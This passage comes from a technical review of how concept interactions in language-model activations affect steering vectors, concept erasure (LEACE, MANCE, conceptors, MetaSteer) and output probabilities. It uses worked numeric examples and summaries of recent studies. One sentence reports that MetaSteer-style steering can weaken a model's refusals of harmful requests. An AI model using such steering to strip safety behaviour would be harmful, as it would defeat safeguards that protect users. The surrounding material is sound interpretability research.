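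Choosing that quantity is easier in these tasks than in ordinary text, because all three inputs come from the same cycle and a rule of arithmetic gives a single correct answer. There is no such rule for predicting what an interaction between register and domain should encode, or whether the model needs that interaction. Arora and colleagues intervened only on the last token, so an interaction that is unused there could still matter at another position.

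## What interactions do to steering and erasing one concept

Steering and erasure usually treat a concept as a single direction. If the concept interacts with its context, a single steering vector moves activations to the wrong place in some contexts, and erasing a single direction leaves some information about the concept recoverable. We can calculate both errors using the worked example with three-number activations.

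### How far one vector misses

The four cell means in that example were:

| | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (6.5, 5, 1) | (1.5, 5, −1) |
| Casual | (5.5, 3, −1) | (2.5, 3, 1) |

The average medical-minus-legal vector is $(4, 0, 0)$. Adding it to the formal legal mean gives $(5.5, 5, -1)$, which needs a correction of $(1, 0, 2)$ to reach the formal medical mean. Adding it to the casual legal mean gives $(6.5, 3, 1)$, which needs a correction of $(-1, 0, -2)$ to reach the casual medical mean. Each correction is twice the interaction in that register's medical cell, because moving from legal to medical must remove the legal cell's interaction, which has the opposite sign, and add the medical cell's.

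Steering harder by multiplying the vector by 1.25 corrects the first number in formal text, but the third number is still wrong by 2, and the first number in casual text moves further off. Adjusting the strength for each register would be enough only for the milder kind of interaction, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.

A vector estimated on formal text alone, $(5, 0, 2)$, moves the legal mean exactly onto the medical mean in formal text. In casual text it moves the legal mean to $(7.5, 3, 3)$, which misses the medical mean by $(2, 0, 4)$. Steering therefore increases the squared distance to the casual medical mean from 13 to 20.

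Averaged over the two registers, the squared error is 10 for the formal-only vector and 5 for the average vector, compared with 21 for no steering at all. No fixed vector does better than the average one on balanced text, because an average minimises squared distances. With $A$ for the domain effect and $I$ for the interaction, as before, the average vector leaves this fraction of the squared gap:

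$$\frac{\lVert I\rVert^2}{\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert I\rVert^2} = \frac{1.25}{5.25} \approx 24\%.$$

With more than two registers, the average squared interaction replaces $\lVert I\rVert^2$. For nouns and verbs in Pythia 1.4B, the fraction would be about 74%.

### What erasing one direction leaves behind

The average difference between the domains lies along the first number, so the simplest form of erasure deletes that number. Two numbers remain:

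| | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (5, 1) | (5, −1) |
| Casual | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |

Both domains now have the same average, $(4, 0)$, but a non-linear probe can still recover the domain from the two remaining numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first number, $a$, shows the register. In formal text, $b = 1$ means medical and $b = -1$ means legal, and in casual text the meanings are reversed. The product $(a-4)\,b$ is 1 in both medical cells and −1 in both legal cells, which is the XOR pattern again.

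The standard method LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, makes the average activation equal for all levels of a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. In this example, LEACE would replace the first number with its best linear prediction from the other two, rather than with zero. It would leave the other two unchanged, so the domain would leak in the same way.

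LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower loss than a probe that ignores the activation. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so medical and legal texts, which have the same average activation after erasure, also receive the same average score. Because the usual training losses are convex, giving every text that average score produces a loss no higher than giving texts different scores. A linear probe therefore can't do better than a constant score, which doesn't require the activation.

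The leak in the example does not contradict this guarantee, because $(a-4)\,b$ is a product, not a weighted sum. A linear probe trained only on formal text can also succeed, since the domain averages there are $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$. LEACE equalised the averages over the whole collection, so its guarantee does not cover each part separately. The guarantee also concerns loss rather than accuracy, so with no noise a suitably placed straight line can still put three of the four cells on the correct side. Leaks of this kind also occur in trained models. For example, separate probes for each word could still tell its noun uses from its verb uses after the shared class direction was removed.

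A linear method can close the leak by removing more directions. The steps in the two registers, $(5, 0, 2)$ and $(3, 0, -2)$, span the first and third numbers, and deleting those two numbers leaves only the second, which encodes register. With $I$ domains and $J$ registers, removing every difference between domains within every register takes up to $(I-1)J$ directions. For eight domains and five registers that is 35, compared with 7 for the main effect alone. Removing the extra directions may also remove information about other concepts. Finding them requires texts with register labels.

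### Erasing what a non-linear probe can find

Methods published in 2026 try to remove the remaining information without labels for the context. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict the concept, then shifts each activation in a direction that weakens the prediction. To avoid disturbing other concepts, it shifts activations only along directions in which nearby activations from ordinary text also vary. It trains a new network after every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another.

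The best version, MANCE++, starts by applying LEACE and then CovMatch, which removes the two directions in which the covariance (how numbers vary together) differs most between the two levels of the concept. An interaction can produce such a difference. In the example, the two numbers left after deletion rise and fall together in medical text and move in opposite directions in legal text. CovMatch would remove the domain, but it would also remove the register, because the two directions it deletes are the only ones left. The loss is less severe in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

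Avitan and colleagues erased gender, sycophancy and safety from the activations of 13 language models, which gives 39 settings. Each setting also had a control concept to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows how accurately a newly trained non-linear probe predicted the erased concept after erasure, in percentage points above chance. The averages include only settings where accuracy on the control concept fell by no more than the stated limit.

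| Method | Leakage, limit of 1 point | Settings within limit | Leakage, limit of 10 points | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 30 | 8.9 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 39 |

Under the looser limit, CovMatch halves the leakage that LEACE leaves. Interactions with an unlabelled context could explain this, but so could simpler differences, such as one group's activations being more spread out. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, and the non-linear steps helped most with gender, which is strongly correlated with profession.

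These comparisons somewhat favour iterative methods. For each limit, Avitan and colleagues report the round with the least leakage on the test data, whereas LEACE produces only one result. MANCE also takes about eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor, while LEACE takes a few seconds. MANCE doesn't guarantee erasure, because a different kind of probe might still recover the concept.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) offer a guarantee under ideal conditions. They train an encoder that turns each activation into a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's label. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the concept. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, no probe of any kind can recover the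 concept from the code, and no other code independent of the concept and computed from the activation retains more information about the activation.

The theory allows activations that are not additive. In the worked example, the encoder could keep only the register, and the decoder could look up the right cell given the domain. Supplying "medical" for a formal legal text would then return $(6.5, 5, 1)$ exactly. But the theory requires everything else in the text to be independent of the concept. If most medical text is formal, erasing the domain completely also removes some information about register, much as erasing number meant erasing the verb in the toy language with "go" and "walk".

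On BERT activations of short biographies, the method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, which Simai and colleagues describe as roughly chance, while profession prediction stayed at about 74%. At a similar level of gender leakage, profession accuracy was only about 61% with Obliviator, an earlier non-linear method, even when it used profession labels. In a comparison on LLaMA-3.2-1B at 81% profession accuracy, gender prediction was still about 63% accurate. The guarantee does not cover these trained networks because they only approximate the ideal conditions. Putting the erased code back into the language model is also awkward, because the decoder needs some value of the concept to produce an activation.

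### How much steering directions vary between questions

The formulas above show how an interaction would affect steering, and a study of 20 concepts suggests how often this matters. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined rank-1 steering, which uses one fixed vector. The concepts included humorous, professional and evil answers, as well as answers full of nautical terms. For each concept, a model answered 100 questions under five pairs of opposed instructions. For each question and pair, they subtracted the activations under one instruction from those under the other, which gave 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer.

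As with the sentiment deltas, the subtraction cancels the main effect of the question. If the remaining difference changes from one question to another, the concept and question interact. Robertson and colleagues scaled the difference vectors to length one and divided up their variation. Averaged over layers, concepts and three models, the question accounted for 42% of the variation and the instruction pair for 16%, with a remainder of 42%.

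The paper calls the remainder an "interaction", in this case between question and instruction. But each combination has only one difference vector, so the remainder also contains chance effects of wording. It also inflates the question's share, because each question's average covers only five instruction pairs. If the remainder is pure noise, a quarter of it, or about 10 percentage points, ends up in the question's share, and the corrected share would be about 32%.

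The 42% is a share of the variation around the average direction, not of the whole steering vector. If the average direction made up half of the squared length of the difference vectors, the question would account for 21% of that squared length before any correction. The activations were also averages over the generated answers, so some of the effect must reflect vocabulary, since a joke about taxes and a joke about dogs use different words.

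To test whether the question's share is related to steering success, Robertson and colleagues searched for the best steering layer and strength for each concept in each model. Another language model rated the answers for coherence and for how strongly they expressed the concept, and the score was the average of the two ratings. A coherent answer with no trace of the concept would score about 50 out of 100. Over the 60 combinations of model and concept, the question's share had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the best score. A related measure, which compares agreement between difference vectors within a question to agreement overall, had a correlation of −0.46. Concepts that ranked higher on this measure also needed a longer search.

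These correlations are moderate, and the 60 combinations are not independent, because the same 20 concepts appear in all three models. Steering also often worked despite the variation. In Gemma 3 27B, the best single vectors scored about 87 on average, slightly above the 86 for simply instructing the model. The steering score is somewhat inflated because it is the best result of a search on the evaluation questions. In Llama 3.3 70B, scores ranged from 94 for a professional tone down to 60 for "evil", which is barely better than no steering.

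Some reported failures of steering probably come from a poor choice of layer and have little to do with interactions. The most effective layer differed a lot between concepts, but many earlier studies used the same layer for all of them. Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers where the difference vectors agreed most closely. Getting within 5% of the best score then took 8.2 trials instead of 13.7, and the final result barely changed.

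### Context also changes how later layers respond

A vector can have different effects in different contexts even when the encoding is perfectly additive. Suppose in such an encoding, legal text has mean activations $(2, 5, 0)$ when formal and $(2, 3, 0)$ when casual, and a unit in a later layer computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 8)$ from the first two numbers. The unit outputs 0 for both. Adding $(4, 0, 0)$, the correct step from legal to medical text, raises its output to 3 for formal text but only to 1 for casual text. The activations contain no interaction, so the difference comes entirely from the later layer.

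Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this kind of dependence for 50 concepts in four models. They represented each concept by a list of words. For a given activation, they calculated how small changes would alter the scores of next tokens, and used this to find the direction that best promoted the listed words. When they applied the best direction for one context in another, it kept only about 10–40% of the alignment that the second context's own best direction achieved, and less than 10% in early layers.

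Shafran and Geva's calculation concerns what the rest of the model does with an activation, and their best direction also depends on which tokens are already likely. An interaction in the encoding concerns how the average activation depends on the text, so this result is not evidence of one. Measuring the medical-minus-legal step in each register tests for an interaction in the encoding. Applying the same step in each register and comparing the outputs tests whether the rest of the model responds to it differently.

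A fixed vector may still work across contexts even when a vector from one context transfers poorly to another. Shafran and Geva report that the best directions for one concept had cosines below 0.2 with each other in most models. If many vectors of length one have a cosine of $c$ with each other, their average has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with each of them. For $c = 0.2$ this is about 0.45, so an average over contexts can fit each context much better than a vector taken from a different context.

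In their analysis, a vector can also fail for two other reasons. The later layers may hardly respond to movement in its direction, or the concept's words may be too unlikely in the current context. The effect of steering fell by 84% in the first case and 95% in the second. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Even a medical vector that matches the encoding exactly will therefore do little at a point in a sentence where no medical word could plausibly come next.

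Shafran and Geva also improved fixed vectors by training linear probes that could use only the directions to which later layers respond strongly, then steering with the probes' weights. The median improvement in steering over ordinary probes ranged from 17% to 118% across the four models, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The new probes often did about as well as a simple difference of averages, so the method mostly corrects a weakness of ordinary probes as steering vectors.

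### Vectors, subspaces and adapters that follow the context

The most direct remedy for an interaction is to use a separate vector for each context, here $(5, 0, 2)$ in formal text and $(3, 0, -2)$ in casual text. Robertson and colleagues propose choosing among several vectors while the model runs, but do not test it. The user has to know or detect the context, and each vector has fewer texts behind it. With $n$ texts per cell and a within-cell variance of $\sigma^2$, noise adds $2\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error of a separate vector but only $\sigma^2/n$ to that of the average vector, which also has the interaction error of $4\lVert\gamma\rVert^2$. Separate vectors are therefore more accurate when

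$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{4\lVert\gamma\rVert^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 50$ and $\lVert\gamma\rVert^2 = 1.25$, more than ten texts per cell are needed. If $\lVert\gamma\rVert^2$ were a tenth as large, more than 100 would be needed.

A vector can also be computed from the activation itself. In the worked example, the second number is 5 in formal text and 3 in casual text, so the rule

$$v(h) = (4, 0, 0) + (h_2 - 4)\,(1, 0, 2)$$

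gives the correct step in both registers without a label. Simai and colleagues' decoder can learn rules of this kind. They run it twice on the same code, once with the current value of the concept and once with the desired value, and add the difference to the activation. They used this to make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic and compared it with a fixed vector at strengths that kept the text about equally close to the topic of the prompt. Lower perplexity means that the original model finds the text more natural.

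| Closeness to topic | Fixed vector: toxicity | Fixed vector: perplexity | Computed vector: toxicity | Computed vector: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.35 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.074 | 3.81 |
| About 0.30 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.037 | 4.77 |
| About 0.26 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.018 | 6.86 |

Without steering, toxicity was 0.163 and perplexity 3.44. The fixed vector accounts for most of the improvement at every strength. It reduced toxicity by 53% at the weakest setting and 82% at the strongest, compared with 55% and 89% for the computed vector. The computed vector needed toxicity labels and a trained autoencoder, but no training of the language model.

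Another approach replaces the single direction with a subspace. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use conceptors, which are matrices that keep the directions in which a concept's activations are large and shrink the others. If $R$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over the activations $h$ and $I$ is now the identity matrix, the conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}.$$

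A direction with strength $s$ in $R$ is multiplied by $s/(s+\alpha^{-2})$, which lies between 0 and 1. The user sets $\alpha$, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps more directions.

Each conceptor needed only 100 pairs of contrasting sentences. For sentiment in two Gemma models, the ten strongest directions of the pooled positive and negative activations contained at least 95% of the squared length of the usual difference vector, compared with about 10% for the directions from positive or negative sentences alone. The paper reports that conceptors matched or outperformed added vectors at layers where the concept took up several dimensions. They also produced degenerate text in 13% of outputs, compared with 58% for added vectors.

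A conceptor cannot do everything an added vector can, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that it can because its subspace contains the difference vector. Multiplying by $C$ can never lengthen an activation, but the step from formal legal to formal medical text in the worked example raises the squared length from 28.25 to 68.25. A conceptor that pools both ends of a concept also does not specify which end is the target. Conceptors produce degenerate text less often, which is a practical advantage but not evidence that they correct for interactions.

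*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small additions to the weight matrices of the attention components instead of adding a vector. The additions stay the same after training, but their effect on activations varies with the text because attention does. The training data are pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same instruction, pooled over many concepts from two existing collections. Each model is trained once, and users can then steer towards concepts that were not in the training data.

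MetaSteer beat prompting in all six models tested on AxBench, which combines concept expression, instruction following and fluency into a score from 0 to 2. MetaSteer scored 1.62 and prompting 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B, but the gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (1.55 and 1.32) and Qwen3-4B (1.59 and 1.53). On a test of personality traits, both methods scored above 4.9 and differed by at most 0.05.

These gains can't be credited to context dependence alone, because MetaSteer also differs from prompting in its training data and number of trained parameters. A fairer test would train a fixed vector for each concept on the same preference pairs. Jafari and colleagues report that their method can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, a risk it shares with simpler forms of steering.

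### When one average vector is enough

A single average vector is a good choice when the interaction is small compared with the concept's main effect. If the interaction's squared size is a tenth of the main effect's, the average vector closes about 91% of the squared gap in the activations.

How accurate a steering vector must be also depends on its purpose. A vector must reproduce the whole step, including the part that depends on register, to make legal text indistinguishable from medical text. Moving activations in roughly the right direction may be enough to make an answer sound more formal or more cheerful. Du and colleagues' tone vectors, for instance, contained only main effects and still changed the tone of most sentences. An error of $(0, 0, 2)$ is also harmless if no later component responds to the third number.

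Some concepts seem to suit a single vector better than others. Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average shift with the ordinary difference vector for 150 concepts. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as the language or format of an answer, and less well for how an argument is framed or developed. This comparison does not directly measure how much the shifts vary between prompts, because the shifts were averaged over prompts first. Robertson and colleagues' data do measure this directly. Moralising and made-up facts had stable directions in all three models, while the directions for humour and sycophancy depended heavily on the question.

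Limited data is another reason to use the average vector, because separate vectors are noisier. The texts should still come in balanced numbers from all the contexts where the vector will be used. A researcher who built and tested a vector only on formal texts would not detect its error on casual ones.

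## Side effects and outputs: when additive activations do not give separable control

If two concepts do not interact, one vector per concept is correct in every context. Steering one concept can still affect the other, even when the interaction is exactly zero. This happens whenever the components that read one concept also respond to the other's vector. Additive activations also need not produce additive outputs, because the last step from scores to probabilities is non-linear.

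### Overlap without an interaction

In the earlier example of overlap without an interaction, the step from legal to medical text was $(4, 0)$ and the step from casual to formal text was $(2, 2)$, ignoring a third number that neither step changes. The table shows how steering changes two possible measures of register. One is the dot product with the register direction, $(1, 1)$, and the other uses only the second number.

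| Vector added | Change in the $(1, 1)$ reading | Change in the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Medical step, $(4, 0)$ | 4 | 0 |
| Formal step, $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 2 |
| Both steps, $(6, 2)$ | 8 | 2 |
| Medical step made perpendicular to register, $(2, -2)$ | 0 | −2 |

A component that uses the first reading responds as strongly to the medical step as to the formal step, so steering towards "medical" would also make the text appear more formal. The two effects add exactly ($4 + 4 = 8$), so this reading shows no interaction either. A component that uses the second number doesn't respond to the medical step at all. Overlap therefore makes side effects possible, but whether they occur depends on how later components read the activation.

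A reading without side effects does not always exist. As *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* points out, a space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, even if the concepts are logically independent. Suppose the example had a third concept, audience, with a step of $(0, 3)$. A reading of register that was unaffected by either domain or audience would need a weight of zero on each number, so it would be unaffected by register too.

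A common remedy is to make the steering vectors perpendicular before adding them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends this for steering several traits at once, but reports that some interference remains. The last row of the table shows a possible reason. Subtracting the part of the medical step that lies along the register direction leaves $(2, -2)$, which no longer affects the first reading but now changes the second as much as a switch from formal to casual text would. It also no longer moves the legal means onto the medical ones.

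The same paper found warmth and sycophancy especially hard to separate. Few training examples had activations that were high on warmth and low on sycophancy, probably because some texts written to show only one trait showed both. Making the vectors perpendicular does not make up for the lack of such examples. With so few of them, researchers also have little basis for measuring an interaction between the two traits.

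### Steering one concept and moving several

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested side effects and interactions separately. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" (active, present, positive, science). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. For each value of a concept, such as "science" for domain, they selected the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with that value.

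The features looked well separated by the usual measures. Most helped predict only one concept, although recovering a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to affect its target concept, but would seldom affect other concepts.

To steer, they set the selected feature to five times its highest value in the training data and converted the result back into an activation. They used a linear probe at the final layer to score each of the eleven concept values before and after steering. Selectivity is the change in the target's score divided by the total change in the other concepts' scores. A selectivity of 1 means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect.

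Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across twelve combinations of model, autoencoder and training data. A selectivity of 0.29 for "science", for example, would mean that each of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment moved about half as much as "science" did. Even the most selective feature scored above 1 in only two of the twelve combinations.

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and compared the change in a score with the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone. The sums predicted the joint changes with an $R^2$ (the fraction of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.98 to 1.00. The predictions were this accurate even when positive sentiment and science were strongly correlated in the autoencoder's training data. Mueller and colleagues call features whose effects add in this way "disjoint", and reserve "independent" for concepts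 that only their own features affect. Their features were mostly disjoint but not independent, like the two steps in the $(1, 1)$ reading.

Two features interact, in the sense used here, if steering one changes the effect of steering the other. Whether the average activations for sentiment and domain form a parallelogram is a separate question, which the study did not measure. One of the three kinds of autoencoder provides little evidence about interactions because it was trained on the final layer, where the linear probe is applied, and a linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is always the sum of its responses to each. The other two kinds were trained on the middle layer, so their results are more informative. They suggest that the second half of the model responds almost additively to these pairs of features.

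The side effects may arise because steering a feature does not reproduce the natural change in a concept. On ordinary sentences, the probe for each concept value was at chance on the other concepts, so a natural change from news to science seems to leave the tense score about the same. Steering the "science" feature, however, often moved the scores of other concepts. One feature out of about ten may point in a different direction from the full natural change, and steering to five times the highest observed value moves activations well outside the range on which the probes were trained. Repeating the test with differences between cell means, at their natural length, would show how many of the side effects remain.

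### What overlap predicts

Overlap between concept directions can also cause errors when nobody steers the model, because it makes concepts harder to read from noisy activations. If two directions meet at an angle $\theta$, a linear readout of one concept that is unaffected by the other needs a weight vector $1/\sin\theta$ times as long as it would if the directions were perpendicular. The longer vector amplifies noise by the same factor, which is 1.4 at 45 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees.

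Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used a similar argument to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong. One of their tasks was two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They recorded Llama-3.2-3B's activations for the two halves of each question separately, subtracted the average activation for questions of the same type, and measured the overlap between the results by their cosine. They kept only questions for which the model answered both halves correctly. Across groups of questions sorted by overlap, accuracy on the full questions fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855.

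The method also helped identify errors when the model had to recall a fact in another language. For each language, the researchers compared the activation for the English version of the fact with the main directions in which texts in that language vary. High overlap predicted more errors within every language tested.

Correlations between group averages can be much stronger than correlations for single items, because averaging removes most of the other differences between items. Lu and colleagues measured the item-level correlation between overlap and a correct answer in small transformers trained to carry out commands such as "jump twice". It ranged from −0.28 to 0.05, so overlap accounted for at most 8% of the variation in correctness. Overlap can help a researcher choose which combinations to test first, but it is a poor predictor of whether any one answer will be correct.

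Lu and colleagues use "interference" to mean overlap between active concepts. Their method cannot detect interactions in the sense of departures from additivity, because it never records the activation for a combination of concepts. This saves computation but leaves no cell mean to compare with the sum of the main effects. The errors could therefore come from the overlap itself or from interactions that tend to accompany it. Measuring both on the same questions would show which predicts errors better.

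Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also use "interact" to mean overlap in *When Language Representations Interact*. They studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words to get a direction, such as English to French. Like Park and colleagues, they adjusted for how the output vectors vary together before measuring the angles between these directions.

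Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising in a space with so many dimensions, and give more weight to the exceptions, which followed linguistic similarity. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French text from Spanish text. Some overlap came from spelling conventions. Directions involving German were related to capitalisation because German capitalises its nouns.

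A test for an interaction would need to cross language with another factor, such as gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". However much the language directions overlap, the step between any two languages could be the same for male and female words, which would mean that language and gender do not interact. Marinov and colleagues suggest that overlap might let a safety filter built for English work partly in Spanish or Portuguese, but they did not test one. When they added a language's vector to activations, the scores of the expected words rose steadily, but this gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

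### From scores to probabilities

A change in scores can have a large or small effect on what a model writes, depending on the scores it starts from. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives token $y$ the log-probability

$$\log P(y) = h\cdot w_y - \log\sum_{y'} \exp(h\cdot w_{y'}),$$

where $h$ and $w_y$ are again the last activation and the token's output vector. If $h$ is additive in two concepts, the first term is additive too. The second term generally is not, because it exponentiates the scores before adding them. The log-odds between two tokens, where this term cancels, are therefore additive, but probabilities and log-probabilities need not be.

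Suppose a model can choose only between "therefore" and "so". In casual medical text, the log-odds of "therefore" are 0. Formal register and legal domain each add 2.

| Cell | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, medical | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Formal, medical | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Casual, legal | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Formal, legal | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Interaction's share of between-cell variation | 0% | 14% | 19% |

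Formal register adds 0.38 to the probability of "therefore" in medical text but only 0.10 in legal text, where the word was already likely. The activations in the two cases differ only in their starting point. If all four log-odds were lower by 2, the probabilities would be 0.12, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.88. Formal register would then add 0.38 in both domains, so the interaction would disappear from the probabilities but remain in the log-probabilities.

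Conversely, an output measure can miss an interaction in the activations. If the interaction is perpendicular to the difference between two tokens' output vectors, it does not affect their log-odds.

Log-odds between fixed tokens are the scale closest to the activations, so they suit questions about how a model encodes or combines concepts. Probabilities are more relevant to how often a steered model will use a word, and for that purpose the interaction in the table is real.

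### Switching off groups of attention heads

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) found almost no interaction in a study of contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse words from earlier in the prompt. For example, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo" when it then has to name the capital of China. The study measures the score of the correct answer minus the score of the distracting one, so the second term in the softmax formula cancels.

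Zheng and Shi looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, where each attention component contains several heads that work separately. They sorted the heads they found into a global group, which mattered for all kinds of relation; a family group, which mattered for related relations, such as those between parts and wholes; and a group for one specific relation. They then switched off the groups in every combination and fitted a regression to the resulting changes in the score difference.

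A regression with only the main effects of the three groups had an $R^2$ of 0.572. Adding every interaction raised it to 0.578, and the two regressions' predictions correlated at 0.995. The gains were similarly small in Mistral-7B (0.523 to 0.528) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.553 to 0.560). Zheng and Shi conclude that the effects of the groups are approximately additive.

The coefficients show that switching off one group can help more when another is already off. Switching off the family group alone improved the score difference by 0.735. If the global group was already off, the improvement was $0.735 + 0.425 = 1.16$, which is 58% larger. For the group specific to one relation, the improvement rose from 0.886 to 1.308.

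The interaction barely affects $R^2$ because $R^2$ depends on the squares of the effects, and the global group's effect is much larger than any other. Its average effect was 2.94, compared with 1.01 for the family group and 1.16 for the third group. The published coefficients imply that the interactions make up about 1% of the variation between the eight combinations. In addition, 42% of the total variation is beyond what either regression can explain, which makes the gain in $R^2$ smaller still. The result supports using additivity to predict the overall effect, but not the claim that each group's effect is the same regardless of the others. Because the result concerns groups of heads rather than concepts, it is not direct evidence of whether the activations are additive.

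### Facts and the tasks that elicit them

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* reports a much larger interaction between the fact a model has to recall and the task that elicits it. The experiment covered 230 facts, such as the capital of France, and up to six tasks, including open questions, multiple-choice questions and judging whether a statement is true. Each combination of fact and task had ten wordings. The outcome measure was the log-probability of the correct answer's first token, corrected for guessing.

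In the three versions of OLMo-3-7B that had been post-trained to follow instructions, the interaction accounted for 0.21 to 0.23 of the total variance. In the final version, the interaction accounted for 0.23, the fact for 0.35, the task for 0.03 and differences between wordings for 0.39. With ten wordings per cell, noise contributes roughly 0.03 of the interaction's 0.23. If we subtract this noise and exclude variation between wordings, the interaction accounts for about a third of the variation between cells.

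The paper also reports that the interaction grows during training, since its share was only 0.04 at an early stage. But the task's share fell from 0.84 to 0.03 over the same period, which would raise the other shares even if the absolute sizes of those effects stayed the same. Relative to the main effect of the fact, the interaction shrank from equal size at the end of the first stage of training (0.10 each) to about two thirds as large in the final model.

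Without the correction for guessing, the interaction's share in the final model was 0.41 instead of 0.23. The paper calls these probabilities "unnormalized", but its description indicates that this analysis used logarithms too, so the difference comes from the correction. If $c$ is the probability of guessing correctly, the correction replaces a probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

For open questions $c$ is zero, so the correction changes nothing. For multiple-choice questions with four options, $c$ is 0.25. Suppose that one fact has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.6 in both tasks. Before the correction, the second fact is twice as probable in each task, so fact and task are additive on a log scale. After the correction, the multiple-choice probabilities are 0.067 and 0.467, a ratio of seven, while the ratio for open questions is still two, so the correction has created an interaction.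 With other numbers it could remove one, and in this experiment it reduced the interaction's share.

Logarithms also give great weight to very small probabilities. The researchers added 0.0000001 to each probability before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. An answer no better than a guess has a corrected probability of zero, so its logarithm becomes about −16, whereas an uncorrected probability of 0.25 has a logarithm of −1.4. A few answers at chance level can therefore strongly influence the corrected analysis. Analyzing the log-odds between the correct answer and a fixed wrong one would avoid both the correction and the softmax total, but it would need a suitable wrong answer for every task.

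Other results in the paper do not depend on logarithms, but not all of them are evidence of an interaction. In 47.9% of the cases tested, the language model could recall a fact in one task but not yet in another that it had begun to master. An additive model can also produce this pattern. The researchers counted a task as mastered once the language model recalled a quarter of its facts, so the language model could still fail to recall many facts in a harder task that it already recalled in an easier one, even if the facts had the same order of difficulty in both.

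Switching off parts of the model gives stronger evidence that the effect is specific to combinations of fact and task. For each combination, the researchers searched for a small set of attention heads and feedforward units that mattered for it and for little else. In tests of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on its target combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. The search penalised effects on other combinations, so the results show that such sets exist, but not that the model stores each fact separately for every task.
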